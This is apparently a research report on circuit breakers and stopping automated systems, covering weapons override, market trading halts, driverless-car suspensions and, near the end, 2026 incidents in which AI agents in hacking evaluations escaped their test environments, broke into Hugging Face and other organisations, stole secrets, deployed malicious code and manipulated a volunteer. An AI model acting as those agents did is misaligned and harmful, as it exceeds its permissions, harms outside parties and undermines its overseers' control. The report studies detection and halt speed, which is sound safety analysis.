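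More time may not be enough if the officer is less accurate than the machine. Suppose a system identifies 1,000 aircraft and gets 10 wrong, and an officer stops it whenever the two disagree. The officer is right 77 percent of the time, as the cadets were in their untimed practice. If the aircraft the machine gets wrong are no harder for people to identify than the others, the officer catches about 8 of the 10 mistakes but also stops the system about 228 times when it was right, or roughly 30 false stops for every mistake caught.

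Few armies would put up with that for long, and the officer would soon learn to trust the machine. Trusting it would be the right choice on average, because the machine is right far more often, but the officer would then catch almost none of its mistakes. Deferring to a good machine can therefore be reasonable, even when it looks like automation bias. To be useful, the officer needs information the machine doesn't have, such as a flight plan or an answer over the radio, and enough time to get it.

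Armies are also giving each person more to check. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American unit, using an AI-based targeting system called Maven Smart System, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller team would have about a hundredth of the time per target.

When people have only seconds to decide, some will not respond at all, so it matters what the weapon does by default. If it carries on unless someone stops it, a mistaken attack goes ahead whenever the operator misses the alert. If it holds fire until someone approves, hesitation protects an airliner but may lose the ship when the target is a missile. Researchers could compare the two arrangements by adding a stop button to the aircraft task and varying only the number of seconds people have to respond.

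## Financial markets: what trading halts have done

An officer with a stop button has to notice a fault and decide to press it. Stock exchanges automated that decision decades ago, and their trading halts provide the longest record of circuit breakers in use.

American exchanges adopted trading halts after October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force later argued that the disorder had itself acted as a crude circuit breaker, because the market ran out of buyers, and that exchanges would do better to plan their halts than to leave them to "chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by American exchanges and trading firms, quotes this passage.

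A planned halt also gives brokers time to reach their clients and to collect more money from those who have borrowed to invest. *Critical Market Crashes* reports this argument but notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. That comparison is weak evidence against halts, since a country may adopt strict ones because its market is fragile.

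### How the American rules work

One set of rules covers the whole market. Software compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its previous closing value once a second. A fall of 7 percent halts trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent halts it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day. If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, the thresholds today are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

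A second set of circuit breakers covers single stocks. Each stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). For most large companies the band is 5 percent either side, so a stock that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Because the band moves with the average, it stops sudden falls but not gradual ones.

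The market-wide threshold has moved repeatedly, usually because the last crisis had shown it to be too low or too high:

| Rules from | First halt at a fall of | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow, then 12% | Share prices rose, so 250 points became a much smaller fall |
| January 1997 | 350 points, then about 5.4% | The first halt came at 4.5%, and officials judged it unnecessary |
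| 1998 | 10% | The flash crash of 2010 reached about 9% and no halt followed |
| 2012 | 7% | Four halts in March 2020, after which the exchanges' study recommended no change |

The 1997 halt is a good example of a false trip. On October 27 the Dow fell 350 points, and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which triggered a second halt and closed the market for the day. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, later found that the fall that triggered the first halt had been matched or exceeded, in percentage terms, on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little evidence that buyers had run out. The breaker was not designed for such ordinary falls, but its threshold was a fixed number of points, which became a smaller percentage of the index as the market rose.

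### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The next crisis began in S&P 500 futures, contracts that let investors bet on the index or protect themselves against a fall in it. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the futures and share regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traces the crash to one very large order on a day when prices were already volatile. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the value of shares it owned.

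The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was used up. This rule rests on the assumption that heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, for example, the program tries to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by passing contracts back and forth among themselves, the program tries to sell 9,000, even though nobody new wants to own them.

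High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the selling at first, as did other intermediaries and longer-term buyers. But *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade over four days and found that the fast traders and other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The slower intermediaries changed their behaviour during the crash, but the fast traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days, which counts against the popular account that they caused the crash by suddenly changing course.

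By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the number available that morning. At its average pace until then, the program could have filled all of those offers in about 23 seconds.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused the futures market for five seconds. The software is designed to act before a chain of "stop" orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level, can set one another off and carry the price outside a permitted range. For the E-mini the range was 6 index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no contracts changed hands. An auction then set a new price, and trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the fall.

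Single stocks had no such pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, and some shares sold for a penny. The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the Dow fell about 9 percent, short of the 10 percent threshold. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading, because under the rules at the time that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large order began.

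### Whether the pause caused the recovery

The timing suggests that the pause stopped the fall in the E-mini. According to IFM (2011), the pause came precisely when the E-mini hit its low of the day. In slides presented that month, SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the rebound from the pause. CME Group, which owns the exchange, said that futures and shares had fallen almost in step until the pause began, when the futures stopped falling and the shares continued down. CME Group had an interest in showing that its safeguard worked, but the regulators' account gives the same order of events.

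However, a breaker that acts only on extreme falls will often act near the bottom even if it has no effect, because most falls that violent end soon. A pause just before the end will then appear to have stopped the fall. Shares are also a poor comparison group, because traders buy in one market and sell in the other whenever prices diverge. Once futures recovered, this trading would have raised share prices too, with or without a pause.

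The big seller's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising, so the recovery can't be explained by the seller giving up. It needed buyers to return in large numbers. A pause followed by an auction helps them return because it collects buy orders that would otherwise arrive one at a time and be absorbed by the selling. The pause probably contributed to the recovery, but nobody can tell from a single case how much of the recovery would have happened anyway.

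An advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well. It also warned that five seconds might be too short if major news was causing prices to fall, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Computers can send new orders in five seconds, but a person needs much longer to find out whether a bank has failed.

Regulators responded to the crash by extending halts to single stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that from June 2010, exchanges had to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. The price bands that later replaced these halts would have prevented many of the trades at a penny, but they were little help against the next well-known failure.

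### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software update cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings the firm neither admitted nor denied.

The fault was in a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A counter was meant to stop the function once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old function, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

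In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. The code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The SEC had approved the exchange's program only on July 3, so firms that wanted to join on the first day had less than a month after approval to get ready. In its order, the SEC didn't blame the deadline, but it said that a simple double-check could have averted the losses.

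From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails naming the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the 89 minutes before the market opened.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. From 212 customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up, but the monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to malfunction as well.

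The average loss was:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

At that rate, a limit that shut off the router after five minutes would have held the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million, or 89 percent. The saving might have been larger, because the failed repair made the later minutes worse and Knight's own trades pushed prices against it, so the average probably overstates the loss in the first five minutes. But much of the loss depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares afterwards, which the order does not break down by minute.

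A limit on positions could have stopped the trading much sooner than one based on time. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. If these positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and would have passed the $2 million limit on the account that held them within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

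Suppose a $2 million limit on the account had triggered a halt, and that stopping the router took another five seconds. Knight would have held about $15 million in unwanted positions. At the actual loss rate of about 7 percent, it would have lost roughly $1 million. A limit that low might trigger false halts on a busy day, because the account also held positions from other sources. The firm could have raised the limit fiftyfold, to $100 million, and still stopped the router in the first minute.

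### Why market-wide halts did not help Knight

A market-wide breaker tracks the index, and Knight was buying 80 stocks while selling 74 others. The two sides nearly cancelled out, so the router could take large losses without moving the S&P 500 much. Single-stock halts were better suited to the problem, since in 37 stocks the price moved more than 10 percent while Knight made over half the trades. But a price can drift that far over 45 minutes without moving 10 percent in any five-minute period, and halting one stock would not have stopped the router from trading the other 153.

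A rule aimed at this problem was already in force. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders that exceed the broker's preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Knight's reviews consisted largely of listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked, and never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The certificate its chief executive signed was mistakenly worded to confirm only that the firm had "processes" to comply. In an earlier, smaller failure in October 2011, a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way. One of its trading groups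 already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, so the firm knew how to build one.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the fault had cost the firm. Avoiding that loss was a far stronger reason to install a working breaker than avoiding the fine, but Knight hadn't installed one because nobody there had imagined this failure.

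### The four halts of March 2020

The current market-wide rules faced their first real test when COVID-19 spread. The S&P 500 crossed the 7 percent threshold on four days:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

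The mechanics of the halts worked. The MWCB Working Group found that exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds each time, and that every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending. Exchanges had rehearsed halts several times a year, and staff were on a shared conference call before the index reached the threshold.

The slowest part of the halt was manual. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff halted futures by hand when they heard the news on the call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges also let some trades through and later cancelled about 5,000 of them.

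On all four days, the index fell further after the halt ended. The Working Group argues that the halts calmed the market, citing smaller price swings after trading resumed. That may be true, but price swings usually shrink after an extreme moment, and nobody can observe the same days without a halt. The group's members were exchanges and trading firms, many of which had helped to run the rules they were judging. Hui Chen, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked in an article by MIT Sloan whether it was necessary to pause so often during a major shock to the economy.

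Investors in March 2020 were reacting to a pandemic and had good reason to think companies were worth less. A trading halt can't restore that lost value, but it can give people time to read the news and find buyers. The Working Group's data are consistent with the March 2020 halts having done this, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a halt would contain a software fault.

### August 2015 and January 2016

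Halting individual stocks can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after falls in China. The S&P 500 fell less than 6 percent at its lowest, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but price bands triggered more than 1,200 pauses in individual stocks and funds. The pauses affected fewer than 500 stocks and funds, so many were paused repeatedly.

Most of the paused securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and normally trade at close to the value of the basket. Traders keep the two in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. A pause protects the price of one share but makes the funds that hold it harder to value. If a fifth of the shares in a basket have stopped trading, nobody knows exactly what the basket is worth, and a trader who buys the fund can't sell those shares to offset the purchase. Many traders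 held back, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

As part of the remedy, some exchanges now limit how far the reopening price can be from the last price. If buyers and sellers can't agree within that limit, the exchange delays the reopening and widens the limit. In March 2020, funds that reopened under this procedure were less likely to pause again within 30 minutes than funds that reopened without it.

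China's market-wide breaker failed. From January 1, 2016, a 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day, and again on January 7, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the breaker that night. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts did not stabilise prices, delayed their adjustment to the right level, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

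The design closely resembled the American rules that had failed in 1997. Both set the first threshold within the range of an ordinary bad day and the second only two or three percentage points below it, and reaching the second shut the market until the next day. After the first halt, investors had good reason to sell immediately, because a further small fall would stop them from trading for the rest of the day. The first two American thresholds are now six percentage points apart, and reaching the second halts trading for only another 15 minutes.

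### The magnet effect

Economists call this rush a magnet effect, in which prices move faster towards a threshold because traders expect the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a model in which investors differ in how optimistic they are, and the optimists borrow to buy more shares. Borrowing is reasonably safe while they can sell at any time. But they can't sell during a halt, and if bad news arrives then, they may owe more than their shares are worth.

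Optimists therefore cut their borrowing as the threshold approaches. They have to sell at a price pessimists will accept, so the price drops further than the news alone would justify. Volatility rises sharply near the threshold, which makes the halt more likely.

A simple calculation shows how much volatility matters. If an index drifts at random, its chance of touching a threshold within a given period is roughly:

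chance of a halt = 2 × (1 − Φ(distance to threshold ÷ volatility))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and volatility is the typical size of a move over the period. Suppose the index is 1 percentage point above the threshold. If its typical move over the next half-hour is 0.5 points, the chance of a halt is about 5 percent. If nervous selling doubles the typical move to 1 point, the chance rises to 32 percent, even without bad news.

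The evidence from real markets is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that market data support their predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined Chinese stocks that hit their daily price ceilings during the market's collapse. It found that on one measure the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold as the index came within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold, though this result rests on a small group of stocks. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite tendency for limits on single stocks, with trading calming down as the price nears the limit.

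In the United States, an official advisory group suggested in 2016 that the first threshold should go back up to 10 percent, because selling in China had intensified as prices neared the 7 percent limit. The Working Group rejected this after the 2020 halts. It noted that the index fell by as much as 6.07 percent on March 11 without reaching 7 percent, and that on the other four days it fell straight past 7 percent after reopening. The group reasoned that if the threshold drew prices toward it, they should have clustered there. The one person who served on both bodies came to agree.

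Their test is fairly weak. A magnet effect would appear in the minutes before a halt, but three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had hardly any time to sell early. On March 9 the index also rebounded to 5.5 percent down soon after reopening, as one would expect if fear of the halt had pushed it too low, although it later fell again. Only March 18 allows a fair test of the theory, because prices slid for two hours before that halt. Under the current rules, the index has never fallen 13 percent, let alone the 20 percent that closes the market for the day, so the threshold where the motive to sell early is strongest remains untested.

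Most likely, the magnet effect exists but depends on how the halt is designed. It should be strong when a halt is close, long and hard to escape, as in China, and weak when the halt lasts 15 minutes. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes another way to reduce it, by triggering the halt when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level. This lessens the side effects in the paper's model, but the result is not based on any exchange's experience.

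### When many traders use similar AI

A halt works partly because traders disagree. The pause in 2010 gave buyers who thought the price was too low a chance to step in. Financial authorities worry that AI could reduce such disagreement. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned that firms using AI to trade could take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying a shock. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund had advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether rapid AI-driven price moves call for new or modified halts.

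Suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of shares, and prices suddenly fall 5 percent. If the funds use different models, three might sell and three might buy, and the market absorbs the orders. If all ten use the same model and its output is to sell a fifth of their shares, about $2 billion of sell orders arrive together and none of the funds is buying. A 15-minute halt then changes little by itself. The model still has the same data when the market reopens, so its output is the same and the selling resumes.

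Longer halts would help if people used the time to overrule their models or if investors with different methods came in. Similar models might also strengthen the magnet effect, since they would all start selling at the same distance from the threshold. Simulations could test these possibilities. The official warnings concern what could happen, and none of the crises described here resulted from traders sharing an AI model. The 2010 seller, for example, used a simple rule.

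### Why markets can be halted

Exchanges have several advantages that designers of circuit breakers elsewhere may lack. All trading in the E-mini takes place on a single platform, so one computer could pause it instantly. American shares trade on many exchanges, which need common rules, shared data feeds and regular rehearsals to stop together. Chicago lost a minute in March 2020 because it was outside the automatic link.

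Markets also have a number to measure, the S&P 500. Everyone can see it and the rules for calculating it are public, so a dispute about whether it has fallen 7 percent is unlikely. It is still an imperfect sensor. Its falls triggered halts four times during the pandemic, but it did not register Knight's problem, which was confined to one firm, because it measures the health of the whole market.

Exchanges can reverse some of the harm by cancelling trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades that were at least 60 percent away from earlier prices, so a person who had sold a valuable share for a penny got it back. But a seller who lost 50 percent did not. Knight had to bear nearly all of its losses. Cancelling a trade hurts anyone on the other side who had relied on it, so exchanges do so only for obvious errors.

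Finally, every trader has to obey a halt. Exchanges will not match orders during one, so a firm that would profit from trading cannot do so, and its rivals cannot use the pause to get ahead. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, treats this central control as the essential feature of a circuit breaker and notes that combat has no such control.

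## Case reports: automated systems that had to be stopped

Exchanges halt trading often enough for researchers to compare halts. Outside finance, most of the evidence comes from reports on single incidents, written afterwards by investigators or the companies themselves. A good report gives real figures for the timing condition: when the fault began, when someone noticed it, who could stop the system, how long the stop took, and how much harm occurred before it stopped. Few reports include all of these, and fewer still record whether haste had reduced testing.

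### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires missiles at them from the ground. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft on their own side. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that a British Tornado was the first, on March 22, 2003, and that both its crew died. A US Navy F/A-18 and its pilot followed on April 2. (Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* puts the first shootdown on March 23.)

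The main public account is a summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense. The Patriot system classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was probably the one classified as an anti-radiation missile. The batteries were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, and their only self-defence role was against anti-radiation missiles. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had "fired in perceived self-defense", according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

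Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder, which identifies the aircraft as friendly. The Board blamed the identification system as a whole, which had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The case is poor evidence that haste led to too little testing, because exercises had exposed the fault before the armed forces went to war with it.

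Rarer errors would have been much harder to find in advance. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights within reach of some 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. If the units observed friendly aircraft 2 million times and mistook one in a million for a missile, they would make two such mistakes on average. A tester who wanted 95 percent confidence that the error rate was below one in a million would need about 3 million observations without a mistake.

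Operators were poorly placed to catch these errors. The Board describes the operating procedure as largely automatic and says the army trained operators to trust the software. Their behavior resembles automation bias, but they were doing what they had been taught. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that says Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had declined. The Board also says a battery could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own headquarters.

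The Board's full report is secret. Its summary omits how many seconds each crew had to decide and what orders batteries received after the first shootdown, so it can't establish why a second friendly aircraft was hit. Riggs (2004) noted in *Blue On Blue* that the Army's investigation had kept the circumstances of both shootdowns secret until then.

Nobody could have fixed most of the causes in the summary in the 11 days between the shootdowns. New transponders, data links and training take months at least. An order to keep launchers on standby takes minutes, and then nothing fires until a person allows it. But the order protects aircraft only if the person who lifts it has more information than the battery has. If that person has a weak link to headquarters and sees the same false track on the screen, the order does little more than add a delay.

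The delay also carries a risk. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The Board still recommended more operator control, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. In a war with hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same reasoning could favour the automatic procedure.

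In a third incident, a Patriot battery targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery's radar, believing it belonged to the enemy. One mistake led to another on the same side, as in the argument about a flash war, but a human pilot chose to respond and the exchange went no further.

### Driverless taxis

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had struck. The taxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Cruise halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country two days later, according to The New York Times' *Cruise stops all driverless taxi operations in U.S* (2023).

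Part of the delay came from a dispute over evidence. The DMV said Cruise had shown it footage that ended when the car came to a complete stop, and that it learned of the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video several times. A regulator that depends on the operator for its facts is slow to detect a fault, even when the operator knows about it within minutes.

The DMV's account implies that the dragging followed that complete stop. If so, the car was in its safe state, standing still, and then moved again with a person in its way.

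No regulator could have acted fast enough to help that pedestrian. A suspension can only prevent later collisions, so its value depends on how soon the next one would have happened. In August the DMV had already told Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated earlier incidents, including a collision with a fire engine. Halving the fleet should roughly halve the number of collisions, but it doesn't make each car safer. Also in August, another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, approved an expansion of Cruise's service. Cruise was growing quickly and planned to start testing in two more cities, which is consistent with haste, but nothing in the account establishes that it had shortened its tests.

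Waymo's suspension of its freeway service in 2026 is better documented. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025 after more than a decade of testing. In May 2026 its cars entered closed construction zones. Mint's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on freeways after California bars its driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the company paused the freeway service and recalled about 3,800 cars. UA.News' *Waymo suspends robotaxi rides on US highways* puts the exact number at 3,871 and dates the recall to June.

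Waymo later resumed the service, and the fault returned. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, another car approached two police vehicles at speed and tried to pass them while they were deliberately slowing traffic (AFP, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, and Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere the same day (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the construction zones and that its cars hit nothing.

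Accounts differ on whether the police incident contributed to the ban. Kelety reports that the ban followed both incidents, but UA.News says the police incident had nothing to do with it. The DMV cited only construction zones as its reason.

Waymo halted its own service in May, as a careful operator should, but the restart was the weak point, because less than six months later its cars made the same kind of mistake. The DMV now requires the company to show that its corrections work. It would take about 3,000 encounters with road works, all without a mistake, to be confident that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong. Waymo can collect some of these safely because it is continuing freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

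A ban also does harm if the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo claims its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than cars driven by people. If that figure is right and holds on freeways, passengers who switch to ordinary taxis face more danger during the suspension. But the figure is the company's own, and it is weak evidence about the risk to road workers in particular.

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu malfunctioned and stopped in the road in Wuhan, China. Some were on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Police attributed the outage to a "system failure", Reuters (2026) reported. They began receiving emergency calls at about 9 p.m. and got every passenger out unhurt, according to EVMagz.

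Authorities suspended Baidu's service in the city. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which relies on unnamed sources, says regulators also stopped issuing new licences nationwide. Baidu had not explained the cause when that report appeared, so it is unclear whether a safety mechanism stopped the cars or they failed. If a safety mechanism stopped them, this was a false trip across a whole fleet. Either way, a car stopped in a traffic lane on an elevated road is not in a safe state, so designers of a central halt for a fleet have to plan where the cars will go.

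### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives times to the minute, which makes it unusually useful for measuring the speed of the response.

The company had several chances to act before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the later incidents did not know how significant this was. On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded a shared software service until it failed. The failure halted the tests for a few days, acting as a crude circuit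 breaker, as the market disorder of 1987 had. After finding that agents had taken control of the service, staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests on July 7.

The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8. They first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of the company's servers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 on July 19, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents the following day.

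Staff did not begin to shut down the test runs until 17:37 on July 19, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems and took over a research cluster. A complete halt within one hour of the alert would have protected the secrets, because the agents did not reach them until 2 hours and 40 minutes after it. By July 23 OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using that family of models, but it found another copy running and stopped it on July 29.

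The June decision is easier to understand given that a hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that sets off security alarms. Staff who see such an alarm during a test therefore have reason to think nothing is wrong. OpenAI still concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

The company also claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on the next incident.

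A simpler limit, a cap on the effort spent on each task, might also have helped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, and the agents most involved had used an extremely large amount of computation. A cap would have stopped many of these agents while they were stuck. It would also have lowered some scores, since a few agents might have solved a hard task legitimately with more time.

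OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). What is known about the warnings in May and June and the response on July 19 therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

### Tests at the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem two weeks later and stopped it much faster. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

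These actions took place between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. It probably helped that the staff who ran the test looked at the alert themselves, that the activity they found was clearly out of bounds, and that OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier had shown what such activity could mean.

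AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. That vigilance may become rarer if people review a shrinking share of new code, as they did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. The company notified the three organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

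One model obtained several hundred rows of a company's live data and, according to a later assessment by Anthropic, also deleted records. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials taken from one of them to get into a security company's database. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

That later assessment also describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search missed and a second found in August. An early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently tried to abort its task but had no way to do so, and it then broke into outside systems.

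Anthropic's halt on July 23 interrupted none of these attacks, because each run had ended long before. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A halt had to come within that time to be useful, but detection took weeks to months. Reuters reported that the company then paused outside hacking tests for several weeks.

### Detection was slower than stopping

| Case | Fault began | Someone noticed | Who could stop it | From notice to halt | Harm by then | Had haste cut testing? |
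|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | March 22 and April 2 | Not public | The crews | Not public | Two aircraft, three deaths | No sign of it; exercises had exposed the identification fault |
| Cruise, 2023 | October 2 | Regulator learned the full facts later in October | Cruise and state regulators | 22 days after the collision | One pedestrian dragged 20 feet | Not established |
| Waymo, 2026 | May 18, again on November 5 | Within days | Waymo and state regulators | 6 days in November | No injuries or collisions, says Waymo | No sign of it |
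| Baidu, 2026 | March 31 | About 9 p.m. that evening | Not public | Up to 2 hours to free passengers | More than 100 cars stranded | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | July 8, after earlier signs | July 19 | OpenAI staff | 5 hours 34 minutes until staff began the halt | 41 servers, four code repositories, 956 secrets | Not established; tests resumed three days after an outage |
| AISI agents, 2026 | July 25 | July 28 | AISI staff | Under 1 hour | None found | No sign of it |
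| Anthropic models, 2026 | January at the earliest | July 23; one case in August | Anthropic and its test partner | Same day, but the runs had already ended | At least three organisations | Not established; nobody had confirmed that the tests were offline |

In all three cases involving AI agents, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem. OpenAI took about eleven and a half days to notice that its agents had reached the internet in July. Its staff then began stopping them in less than six hours, about 2 percent of the total time. The split was similar at AISI. A faster kill switch would have helped these organisations very little, but it would have prevented most of the loss at Knight Capital, where staff saw the problem almost at once.

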